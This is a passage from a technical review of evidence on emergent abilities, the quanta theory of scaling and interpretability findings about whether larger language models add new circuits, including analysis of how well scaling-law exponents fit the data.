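Most of the argument about sudden learning has concerned test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, with a broadly similar architecture, later did better than chance at 540 billion.

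Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were artifacts of how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, steady improvement in that probability looks like a sudden jump in the score.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
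|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 74% |

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss improved even at model sizes where scores were near chance. But they did not think scoring explained everything, because emergence also occurred on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

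A model's loss on multiple-choice questions can fall without the model getting better at answering them. Suppose the answer is one of the letters A to D, and a small model gives each letter a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 nats. A larger model learns that the answer has to be one of these letters and gives each of them 25%. Its loss falls to 1.39 nats, but it still knows nothing about the subject and can only guess. Accuracy rises above 25% only when a model begins to favour the right letter. Because the early fall in loss comes from learning the format, we could not extrapolate it to predict when a model will learn the subject.

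Zhao and colleagues observed this format problem directly. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 language models new random values, then trained 80 copies of each model on news mixed with questions from MMLU. With 10% MMLU data, some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not produce valid answers, while the rest scored 25% or more. All the copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better.

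Zhao and colleagues still saw the small model's two groups when they measured loss instead of accuracy. They found the same for addition using the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously with the model's predictions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also cites evidence of emergence on continuous measures. The choice of metric therefore can't explain every jump. However, the Qwen experiment only partly substitutes for pretraining from scratch, because most of each model was already trained and the skill that separated the groups was largely a matter of format.

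Schaeffer and colleagues showed why a jump in a test score is poor evidence of a jump inside the model, which removes one popular argument for the quanta theory. But scaling laws describe loss, which is already a continuous measure, and loss still dropped abruptly when induction heads formed. A smooth benchmark average also does not show that the model improved smoothly on each question, because averaging can hide abrupt changes. A smooth scaling law can hide steps on individual tokens for the same reason.

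### Progress before the loss falls

A network can be learning even while its loss is flat. Barak and colleagues found in 2022 that networks learning sparse parity made steady progress before their predictions improved. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this earlier work showed the network's weights growing more similar to a solution, but did not show that the network was already computing useful intermediate results.

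Naidu and colleagues studied transformers trained on ten algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers and searching a graph. On six of the tasks, the loss improved little at first as training computation increased, then fell steeply. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular quantity from a model's activations. When the task was adding binary numbers, for instance, they looked for the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column. The probes could detect some of the carries while the loss was still on its plateau.

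To test whether the models used these features, the researchers removed the direction the probe had found for each one. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from about one billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Removing another feature, the next digit of the first number, had no measurable effect in 16-bit addition, but that feature was essential in 32-bit addition.

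The loss before these deletions was close to zero, so they show only that the feature matters in a model that can already add, not that the features on the plateau developed into the final circuit. Many of the early features again became harder to read at the largest training budgets, and Naidu and colleagues suggest that the models may have switched to other representations.

We should expect hidden progress if a circuit is nearly useless until all its parts work. In the model by Nam and colleagues, the strength of a skill might grow from one millionth to 5% of its final value, a 50,000-fold increase, while the squared error on that skill falls by only about 10%. A quantum might therefore develop gradually in the weights but appear suddenly in the loss. This doesn't affect the derivation of the scaling law, which depends only on the effect on prediction. But it makes "learned or not" a poor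 description of the network itself, and a researcher looking for circuits may find one before the loss has fallen.

### Breakthroughs inside a single token's curve

Even the loss on one token is a sum of several effects, so a model could learn a skill suddenly without a visible step in any token's loss curve. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for separating these effects. Training moves a network through a space with one dimension for each parameter, and POLCA divides the change in a token's loss among directions in that space. This is like dividing a hiker's descent into the part due to walking north and the part due to walking east.

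The method has three steps:

1. At each snapshot, find the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, and build up a set of perpendicular directions. Discard those along which the average loss did not improve over training.
2. For each example and direction, multiply the slope of the loss in that direction by the distance the network moved in it, and add a correction for curvature. This estimates how much that movement changed the loss.
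3. Add up these changes over training to get one curve for each example and direction. Within each direction, group examples whose curves are alike.

To first order, if $b$ is a direction of length 1 and $\theta_t$ is the list of parameters at snapshot $t$, movement along $b$ changes the loss on example $z$ by

$$\big(b\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient. The same example can belong to different groups in different directions, as a polygenic prediction should.

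Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position. POLCA also separated examples that needed a carry, a skill that the ordinary curves did not reveal. In language models trained on English text, POLCA again found interpretable groups.

This lets researchers investigate the polygenic reply, which predicts that tokens that share a skill will improve together along some direction. But the method is not yet a strict test of whether the improvement is sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the moment when the curve accelerates most, and even a gradual or noisy curve has such a moment. They also search many directions and group similar curves, which makes it easier to find a few that look abrupt.

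A useful control would be to apply POLCA to a network known to improve gradually, such as a fixed-feature model from the refinement theory, with learning rates spread evenly enough to avoid steps. If POLCA found just as many breakthroughs there as in language models, the breakthroughs in language models would be weak evidence for quanta. Finding far fewer would make the case for sudden learning beneath the average much stronger.

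## Do larger models contain new circuits?

If scaling adds circuits, a larger model should contain circuits that a smaller model trained on the same text lacks, not just better versions of the same ones. Checking this requires listing the circuits in each model and comparing the lists. Researchers have tried several methods, but none yet produces a reliable list.

### Searching for quanta with gradients

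Michaud and colleagues made an early attempt in 2023. They started from the gradient of the loss on a single token, which shows how a small change to each parameter would change that loss. If a model uses the same module to predict two tokens, the two gradients should be large in the same places. If it uses different modules, they should overlap little. The search had three steps:

1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, predicts with a loss below 0.1 nats (a probability above 90%). On a token that the model gets wrong, it may have no mechanism to find.
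2. Compute the gradient for each token and measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
3. Use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into a chosen number of groups, such as 400, with similar gradients together.

Many of the groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numerical sequence, and the right answer was a different number each time. In most groups, the predicted word or symbol was always the same, but the examples usually also shared a reason for predicting it. In a separate model trained on children's stories, one group consisted of commas after opening phrases such as "One day".

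If the groups are quanta, their sizes show how often the model uses each one. Given Pythia's scaling exponent of 0.083, a log-log plot of size against rank should have a slope of −1.083. Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many numbers of groups and fitted a line to the upper edge of the resulting curves between ranks 100 and 1,000. The slope was −1.24, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

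This is weak support, because slopes between −1.04 and −1.44 correspond to values of $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about five times as many quanta if $\alpha$ is 0.44, but over 30 million times as many if it is 0.04. The method was also inaccurate when Michaud and colleagues tested it on multitask sparse parity, giving a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. That error is larger than the gap between −1.24 and −1.083 in the comparison for language.

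The sample was also small. With a slope of −1.083, the quantum at rank 100 would help predict about five of 10,000 random tokens, and the one at rank 1,000 fewer than one. Selecting well-predicted tokens raises these numbers somewhat, but the slope still depends on groups of a few tokens each. The resulting list of skills also omits copying from a repeated sequence, one of the most heavily used skills. Michaud and colleagues left out tokens that the model could predict this way because they are common and the method grouped them poorly.

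Even a precise slope would not show that larger models add circuits. The groups come from a single small model, and only from tokens it already predicts well, so they can't include anything that only a larger model has learned.

### The same algorithm at several sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) directly compared circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It used four tasks that small models can learn. In one, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John". In another, it must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The other two tasks were matching a pronoun to a name and matching a verb to its subject.

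The researchers treated each model as a network of attention heads and feed-forward layers, and estimated how much each connection mattered to the task. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced the activations in the rest of the network with those from an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. They repeated this for snapshots throughout training.

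The important components appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and heads that copy the correct name between 2 and 8 billion. In the task with two names, the models from 160 million parameters upwards also used much the same algorithm:

1. Some heads detect that one name, "John", has already occurred.
2. Others use this information to steer later heads away from that name.
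3. The last heads copy the remaining name to the output or reduce the probability of the repeated one.

Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the relevant effect went through each step of the algorithm. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The algorithm stayed stable even when individual heads changed roles. For example, one head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion.

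Circuits also tended to have more components in larger models. The correlation between circuit size and model size was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for the two-name task and for verbs, and 0.9 for years. With only five models, correlations of 0.6 and 0.72 could easily arise by chance. If the trend is real, larger models run the same algorithm on more components, which looks more like a larger version of an old circuit than a new one. This growth would also conflict with the quanta model's assumption that a quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters. If every circuit grew in proportion to the network, there would be no room for new ones.

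But counting components is a crude way to measure this growth. The smallest Pythia model in the study has 48 attention heads and the largest has 1,024, so several heads in the large model may together do what one head does in the small model. Some of the growth also came from new components. The 160-million-parameter model did the two-name task without the heads that specifically detect duplicate tokens, while larger models used them.

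The choice of tasks limits what the study can show about added circuits. Nearly all the models ended training with about the same performance on each task, so the circuits for these tasks can't explain why the larger models have a lower loss. A circuit that only large models have would have to serve a task that small models fail, and the study includes one such case. The 70-million-parameter model never learned the two-name task, so the circuit for that task exists at 160 million parameters but not at 70 million. However, there was only one training run per size, so the random seed could be responsible.

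Tigges and colleagues take the similar timing as evidence for the quanta model. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so they would encounter common skills equally often and learn them at about the same time. But any theory in which the data determine the order of learning would predict this, including one in which larger models merely refine what they have learned.

### When a different circuit is not a new mechanism

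Finding a different circuit in a larger model would not by itself show that the model computes anything new. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found different circuits for the same computation within a single model. In their main task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of tokens, and they varied only how common the sequence's tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

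The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different connections, but this doesn't show that the models had separate mechanisms for rare tokens. When each circuit was tested on tokens of every frequency, the connections found only with rare tokens were also useful for common ones, and vice versa. A core of connections shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

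Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also gave different circuits. A network often has several routes for the same information, and the search keeps only some of them. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the tests found two mechanisms in those models. The researchers did not look for differences between features within a component, so specialisation at that level remains possible.

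The size of a circuit also depends on the unit used to measure it, so any claim that circuits grow with scale has to specify the unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, circuits made of features had about a tenth as many units as circuits made of neurons, although removing either kind damaged performance about equally.

The consistency across Pythia sizes may also be partly due to the models' shared design and training data. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters with different architectures and found different circuits for the same tasks. If models of the same size can differ this much, comparisons between small and large models have to keep the architecture and data fixed, or a difference in design could be mistaken for an effect of scale.

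### What a sparse autoencoder counts

Features offer a finer unit than attention heads, but superposition spreads them across overlapping directions, so researchers can't read them off individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It converts a model's activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f_i(x)$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation as

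$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,v_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $v_i$ is a learned direction, and $M$ is the number of directions in the dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries. For instance, if an entry is active only on passages about bridges, researchers label it a bridge feature.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which reports work that Anthropic first published in 2024, trained three sparse autoencoders, or dictionaries, of different sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet. It found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to include a feature for it. For example, a small dictionary has features only for the chemical elements that people write about often, and larger dictionaries add features for elements mentioned less often.

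This looks very much like the ordering in the quanta model, with common items first and rare ones later. But only the dictionary grew in this experiment. The language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, stayed the same and already represented the rare elements that the small dictionary missed. The result shows that a language model has a long tail of rare features, as the quanta theory requires, but it does not show that larger language models have more of them.

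The number of dictionary entries isn't a count of the model's features either. Larger dictionaries tend to split one entry into several more specific ones, a pattern known as feature splitting. They might replace an entry for mathematics with entries for algebra, geometry and statistics. The model is the same in both cases, and no level of detail is obviously the right one for counting its features.

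Splitting is especially misleading when a feature is a continuous quantity rather than something present or absent. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies an example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with lines of a fixed width, it has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must keep a running character count and compare it with the line width. It also has to judge whether the next word will fit.

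The researchers found that the model represents the character count as a position along a curve that winds through a few dimensions of its activations. Attention heads twist this curve so that the model can compare the current count with the line width and estimate how much room is left. A sparse autoencoder can describe activations only by adding up separate directions, so it covers the curve with several features, each active over its own range of counts. A larger autoencoder could split the same curve into more features with shorter ranges, but the model would still have only one counting circuit.

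Such curves and surfaces, called feature manifolds, can also prevent a larger dictionary from finding rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) analyses this problem with the same kind of capacity trade-off that Brill used for clusters of data. Suppose that the frequency of the $k$-th feature falls as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and that giving a feature $m$ dictionary entries reduces its reconstruction error as $m^{-s}$. The best division gives the $k$-th feature a number of entries proportional to

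$$k^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+s)}$$

If $s$ is smaller than $\alpha$, a few common manifolds take up most of the dictionary, and the number of distinct features found grows only as $M^{(1+s)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, a dictionary ten times as large yields only 5.6 times as many distinct features. The rest of the new entries describe common features in finer detail.

The line-break circuit also shows why it is hard to tell whether an improvement adds a circuit or refines one. A small model might have a rough character count that often puts the break one word too early or too late. A larger model could use the same curve and comparison but estimate the remaining space more precisely. A dictionary trained on the larger model might contain more counting features, even though the model only has a refined version of the same circuit.

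### Comparing features between sizes

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) notes that separately trained sparse autoencoders disagree on most features even when only the random seed differs. If we trained one on each model and matched the results, many features would therefore appear to be exclusive to the larger model even if both models represented exactly the same things.

Training one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models has the opposite bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that the standard crosscoder favours shared features because each one helps to reconstruct both models' activations. It would therefore tend to miss features that only the larger model has.

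Ognev and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters from different families. It retained 96.6% of the reconstruction quality of separate dictionaries, which suggests that the models represent much the same things. But the training method encourages agreement by requiring each model's features to help reconstruct the other models' activations. The four models are also about the same size, so the result doesn't show how representations change with scale.

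Chen, Merullo and colleagues (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025) compared smaller and larger models within three families. They learned a linear map, plus a constant shift, from activations in the middle of the small model to activations in the large one, and another map back. This let them run the first layers of one model and finish the computation in the other. They could also translate a model's activations into the other model's space and back, and measure how much this raised the model's loss.

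| Models | Small to large to small | Large to small to large |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | under 1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 70M and 160M | under 1% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | under 1% | 13% |

The small model's activations survive the round trip almost intact, while the large model's activations lose something. This could be because the large model represents everything the small one does and more, or because it represents exactly the same features with less interference. The small model has fewer dimensions, so a linear map into its space has to discard some directions or make them overlap. Even if the features were the same, this would bring the interference back and could raise the loss in the same way.

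Chen and colleagues then looked at which features carry over from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. They had another language model rewrite sentences so that the structure stayed the same but the content changed, for example from buying fruit to fostering animals. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version, and semantic otherwise. Structural features mostly kept their role in the larger model, while some semantic features carried over very well and others hardly at all.

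The researchers suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the core of language processing stays similar. This would fit the theory that scaling adds rare quanta. But they tested only features from the smaller model's dictionary, so they identified no feature unique to the larger model. Where a semantic feature failed to carry over, the larger model may represent the same thing differently.

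In another experiment, they found a direction in one Gemma model that made it answer in a particular language, then mapped that direction into the other Gemma model. The transfer tended to work better for more common languages. This may be because small and large models represent common features most similarly, as the quanta theory predicts, but the map could also be more accurate for languages that appear more often in the text used to train it.

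*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Dravid et al., 2026) reports that groups of neurons that recur across models respond more selectively as the models grow. This suggests reduced interference, since we would expect the same result if a wider network no longer had to use the same neurons for unrelated features. Larger models may well both add rare features and separate the old ones better. If so, the total number of features would not show which change lowers the loss.

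### Modules recovered from a training run

Minniti and colleagues looked for quanta in a small transformer that turns numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". It had three layers and about 29,000 parameters, and learned from only 300 numbers. Unlike the gradient clustering of 2023, their method uses the whole training run:

1. For each predicted word and each stretch of training, estimate how much the overall change in the parameters improved that prediction.
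2. Approximate these estimates with a small set of modules. Each module has a yes-or-no list of the predictions it serves and a curve showing when training built it.
3. Add modules one at a time until the next would explain less than 3% of the variation in its layer. This gave 13 modules.
4. Build a new model from the modules and train it to reproduce what the transformer's layers do at 200 snapshots.

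The rebuilt model had about a third as many parameters as the original transformer. Given the correct preceding words, it predicted the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. Many of its internal parts had recognisable roles, such as adding words after "hundred". Modules that formed later tended to contribute to fewer predictions, as the theory predicts, although the method did not require this.

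The match was much worse for complete answers. The transformer wrote 70.3% of unfamiliar numbers entirely correctly, while the rebuilt model managed only 45.7%. The rebuilt model had no clear part for handling zeros inside a number such as 3002, where the transformer made its largest errors. The researchers caution that the transformer might still handle zeros using several parts together.

Their test of the yes-or-no assumption is the most relevant to the quanta theory. Across the three layers, the 13 modules explained 45% to 53% of the variation in how much training helped each prediction on held-out examples. A description of the same size that allowed partial and negative contributions explained 75% to 79%. Part of the difference exists because training sometimes makes a prediction worse, which the modules cannot represent. Even so, treating each module as either needed or not needed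 loses much of what happened during training.

The number of modules also depends on the cutoff, and a 1% cutoff gave 22 instead of 13. All the results come from one training run, so another run might produce different modules. The connections between the modules are only one possible reconstruction of the original circuit. The task can also be solved by a short, known procedure, unlike most of what a language model does.

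Researchers have not yet used the method to compare models of different sizes, but it could be well suited to this because it describes a module by the predictions it helps make, not by its location in the network, so the description works for a model of any size. Researchers could train small and large transformers with several seeds each, then look for modules that appear in every large model and no small one. They would have to match the modules by function, since the experiments with Pythia circuits show that structure can be misleading.

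### Three pictures of what scaling does

In his January 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, Michaud considered three ways a model might change internally as it grows. In the first, which is the original quanta theory, the larger model keeps the smaller one's parts and adds rarer ones. This would make small models good subjects for interpretability, because a researcher who understood one would already understand the most widely used parts of a large model. Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that understanding a network might then reduce to listing its quanta, which researchers could perhaps translate into something like computer code. However, the list would be extremely long, because much of language prediction would depend on rare quanta.

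In the second picture, scaling rearranges everything. A large model uses different circuits even for problems that smaller models already solve, so researchers have to study each new model from scratch. The quanta theory's derivation would no longer apply, because it assumes that models of all sizes learn the same list of quanta in the same order. Pythia models of different sizes use similar algorithms, and small models' activations map easily into larger ones. Both findings count against the extreme version of this picture, but neither rules out rearrangement in the more complex abilities that small models lack, where it would matter most.

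The third picture is that larger models add parts that are useful very often but too hard for smaller models to learn, because of their conditional complexity or the capacity they need. One example might be a general method for tracking an argument over several pages, which could improve predictions in many kinds of text. Interpretability research on small models would then miss some of the most important parts of large ones. But there might be relatively few such parts, so studying them directly in large models could be more manageable than cataloguing millions of rare skills.

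This third possibility also makes the token-level evidence harder to interpret. A new part that helped a little on a large share of tokens would slightly lower the loss on all of them at once, much as refinement or reduced interference would. Gradual improvement on most tokens is therefore compatible with models adding new circuits, provided those circuits are widely useful.

Removing a circuit from a large model could help distinguish these explanations. If the circuit is new and rarely used, removing it should damage predictions on a small set of tokens and leave the rest alone. If it is new and widely used but hard to form, removing it should damage predictions across many kinds of text, and the large model's loss on the affected tokens should rise to roughly that of small models that lack the circuit. If it is a refined version of an old circuit, removing it should make the large model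 worse on the affected tokens than a small model that has the rough version.

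## Do the theories predict the measured exponents?

On the quanta account, the exponents for parameters and data both depend on a single number, $\alpha$. Measuring one exponent therefore predicts the other. Since $\alpha_N = \alpha$ and $\alpha_D = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$,

$$\alpha_D = \frac{\alpha_N}{1+\alpha_N}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{1}{\alpha_D} = \frac{1}{\alpha_N} + 1$$

Matching both exponents is a harder test than matching either one alone, because adjusting $\alpha$ cannot fit every possible pair. The simplest refinement theories instead predict that the two exponents are equal.

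### Parameters against data

The best-known measurements come from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues modeled loss as the sum of a floor, a parameter term and a data term, a formula often called the Chinchilla law after one of their models. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the losses of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, refitted the formula and got different constants.

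| Fit | Measured α_N | α_D predicted by the quanta model | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The predicted data exponent is too low every time. More seriously, $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ is always smaller than $\alpha$, so the data exponent should be smaller than the parameter exponent, but it is larger in the fits by Kaplan and by Besiroglu.

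The Kaplan exponents are a poor test, though. When exponents are this small, the data exponents predicted by the quanta relation and by simple equality differ by only 7%, and the measured exponent is well above both. Kaplan and colleagues also stopped each data-limited run at its lowest test loss, and on multitask sparse parity the same practice raised the data exponent above the prediction.

The other two fits describe the same models, but Hoffmann's constants come within about 10% of the quanta relation, while Besiroglu's come within about 5% of equality. The theory that looks right therefore depends on how one fits the curve.

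Michaud and colleagues made this comparison in 2023, before the refit, using exponents from several earlier studies. In one of those studies, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, most pairs had a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, as the quanta model predicts. But Michaud and colleagues found the published results overall "too messy" to support or contradict the model. They also measured how the loss of individual Pythia models fell with training steps. The exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06, so this time the prediction, 0.077 for $\alpha = 0.083$, is too high. This may be partly because a model's loss curve flattens as it approaches the limit set by the model's size.

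### What a wrong exponent counts against

These failures are evidence against the assumptions that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters and takes the same number of examples to learn. They are not evidence against discreteness, since gradual learning can produce the same exponents.

Suppose instead that the number of examples needed to learn a quantum scales with its rank as $k^\delta$. Then $\alpha_D = \alpha/(1+\alpha+\delta)$, and matching the three fits requires $\delta$ to be about −0.28 for Kaplan, −0.13 for Hoffmann and −0.40 for Besiroglu. With $\delta = -0.40$, a quantum ten times further down the list needs 40% as many examples. Later quanta could need fewer examples if networks build later skills out of earlier ones.

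Rare quanta might also take up more parameters, which would lower $\alpha_N$ without changing $\alpha_D$. To match the refit this way, a quantum ten times further down the list would have to be nearly five times as large. A third explanation is that Hoffmann's models, which saw each piece of text about once, were limited by training steps rather than examples. If the number of quanta learned grows in proportion to steps, as it can with Adam, the two exponents are equal, which is close to what the refit found.

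With this much freedom, the theory can fit almost any pair of exponents. Researchers could test each repair, but nobody has measured how many examples or parameters a language model needs for individual skills.

A wrong exponent is also weak evidence against the theory, because exponents can be wrong even when the theory's assumptions hold. Michaud and colleagues designed the sparse parity task to satisfy those assumptions, yet the measured exponent for training steps differed from the predicted value by more than any exponent in the table above.

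### When parameters and data are both limited

The exponents so far apply when one resource is scarce and the other plentiful. Real training runs are usually somewhere in between. Let $n_N$ be the number of quanta that a network has room for, and $n_D$ the number for which its training text contains enough examples. In the simplest quanta law, the number learned, $n$, is the smaller of the two.

That is too rigid, since larger models reach a given loss with less data, as Kaplan and colleagues found. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* allows for this by softening the limit:

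$$\frac{1}{n^{\rho}} = \frac{1}{n_N^{\rho}} + \frac{1}{n_D^{\rho}}$$

$\rho$ sets how sharp the limit is, and a very large $\rho$ recovers the simplest law. With $\rho = 1$, a network with room for 1,000 quanta, trained on text that supports 1,000, learns only 500. A network ten times as large learns 909 from the same text, and one a hundred times as large learns 990.

Since the reducible loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, this gives

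$$L = L_{\text{floor}} + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\rho}} + \frac{B}{U^{\rho/(1+\alpha)}}\right)^{\alpha/\rho}$$

where $U$ is the number of unique training tokens, not counting repeats. The study calls this the SoftQ law, and the version with $\rho$ fixed at 1 the Quanta law. Kaplan and colleagues had already used a joint formula with a single exponent outside the brackets. If their two exponents obeyed the quanta relation, it would be the SoftQ law with $\rho = 1+\alpha$ and no floor.

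The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for parameters and data, so it implies that going from 100 million to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for a model of any size. If one exponent instead applies to the sum of the two terms, a small model gains less from the extra text than a large one, because it has little capacity to learn what that text contains.

To compare the laws, the researchers trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million unique tokens. They made 16 to 64 passes over the text and tuned the training settings separately for each of the 20 combinations. The benefit of extra text grew with model size, contrary to the Chinchilla law. They then fitted each law to all 20 results, to the 15 results with fewer than 400 million tokens (to predict the other five), and to a separate set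 of models trained by Kim and colleagues. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in nats.

| Law | Constants to fit | All 20 results | Predicting the 400-million-token results | Models of Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law had about half the error of the Chinchilla law and used one fewer constant. A seven-constant law that Muennighoff and colleagues designed for repeated data did little better than the Chinchilla law. The Chinchilla law's worst error was on the smallest model trained on the most text, where it predicted a loss 0.06 nats too low. It overestimated the benefit of text that the model was too small to use.

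This is good evidence that parameters and data limit some shared quantity. It is much weaker evidence that the quantity is a number of skills, because a refinement theory could use the same kind of formula, with $n$ as the number of eigenmodes the network has fitted.

The fits also don't test the predicted relation between the exponents, because the Quanta and SoftQ laws both assume it. The fitted $\alpha$ is unstable too. Fitting SoftQ gave an $\alpha$ of 0.14 for the study's own models and 0.59 for those of Kim and colleagues, although both groups took their text from the same web collection. Halving the reducible loss would take 130 times as many parameters at the first value and about three times as many at the second. If $\alpha$ described how often each skill is needed to predict this text, the two values should be close.

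Much of the disagreement probably comes from the floor, which SoftQ put at 0.31 nats for one set of models and 2.44 for the other. A lower floor leaves more loss to explain and makes the remaining curve shallower, so the fit can offset a lower floor with a smaller exponent. When the researchers left out the results with 400 million tokens, the fitted floor fell to nearly zero, which would make text almost perfectly predictable. Yet that fit predicted the omitted results best. A law can evidently predict very well within the range of its data, and even slightly beyond it, while its constants mean very little.

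The study's Chinchilla fits left both exponents free, so they do allow a test of the relation. The fitted exponents were 0.52 for parameters and 0.29 for data on the study's own models, and 1.16 and 0.46 on those of Kim and colleagues. From the parameter exponents, the quanta relation predicts data exponents of 0.34 and 0.54. Both are about 17% too high, but the relation correctly predicts that the data exponent is the smaller one in each pair. These models also made many passes over a limited text, the situation that the quanta derivation for data describes. But the exponents come from the law that fitted worst. A better test would fit a SoftQ-like law with the data exponent left free and check whether that exponent is close to $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

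The choice of law also affects estimates of how much a training method helps. The researchers had developed a method that also trains the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, and they used the laws to express its benefit as an amount of text. For a very large model with 200 million unique tokens, the method was equivalent to having 1.34 times as much text under SoftQ, 1.47 times under the Quanta law, and only 1.06 times under the Chinchilla law.

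### An exponent from the statistics of text

A theory can predict a scaling exponent without any reference to skills or circuits. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the idea that a model trained on more text can make use of words further back. Their formula for the data exponent needs two properties of the text:

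- The entropy exponent $\gamma$ describes how much a longer context helps. If $H_n$ is the lowest possible average loss for a predictor that sees only the last $n$ tokens, then $H_n - H_\infty$ falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.
- The correlation exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly the statistical connection between tokens weakens with distance. The strongest correlation between tokens $n$ places apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

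The exponent follows in three steps:

1. Any correlation estimated from $D$ tokens has random error of about $D^{-1/2}$. A model can detect the connection between tokens $n$ places apart only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than this, so the useful context reaches back a distance $n^*$ proportional to $D^{1/(2\beta)}$.
2. Suppose that the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance. Its loss is then close to $H_{n^*}$.
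3. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to $(n^*)^{-\gamma}$, or $D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$, which gives $\alpha_D = \gamma/(2\beta)$.

If $\beta$ is 0.88, for instance, ten times as much text makes the useful context 3.7 times as long. With $\gamma = 0.325$, this longer context removes about 35% of the reducible loss.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They computed $\beta$ directly by counting pairs of tokens. Counting every possible context is infeasible, so to get $\gamma$ they estimated $H_n$ from the loss of a well-trained model at each context length. Models with different architectures gave similar curves, which suggests that $\gamma$ depends mostly on the text. They then trained transformers on increasing amounts of each dataset. The measured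 exponents below are given as 95% intervals, based on the five smallest amounts.

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.172–0.198 | 0.177–0.195 |
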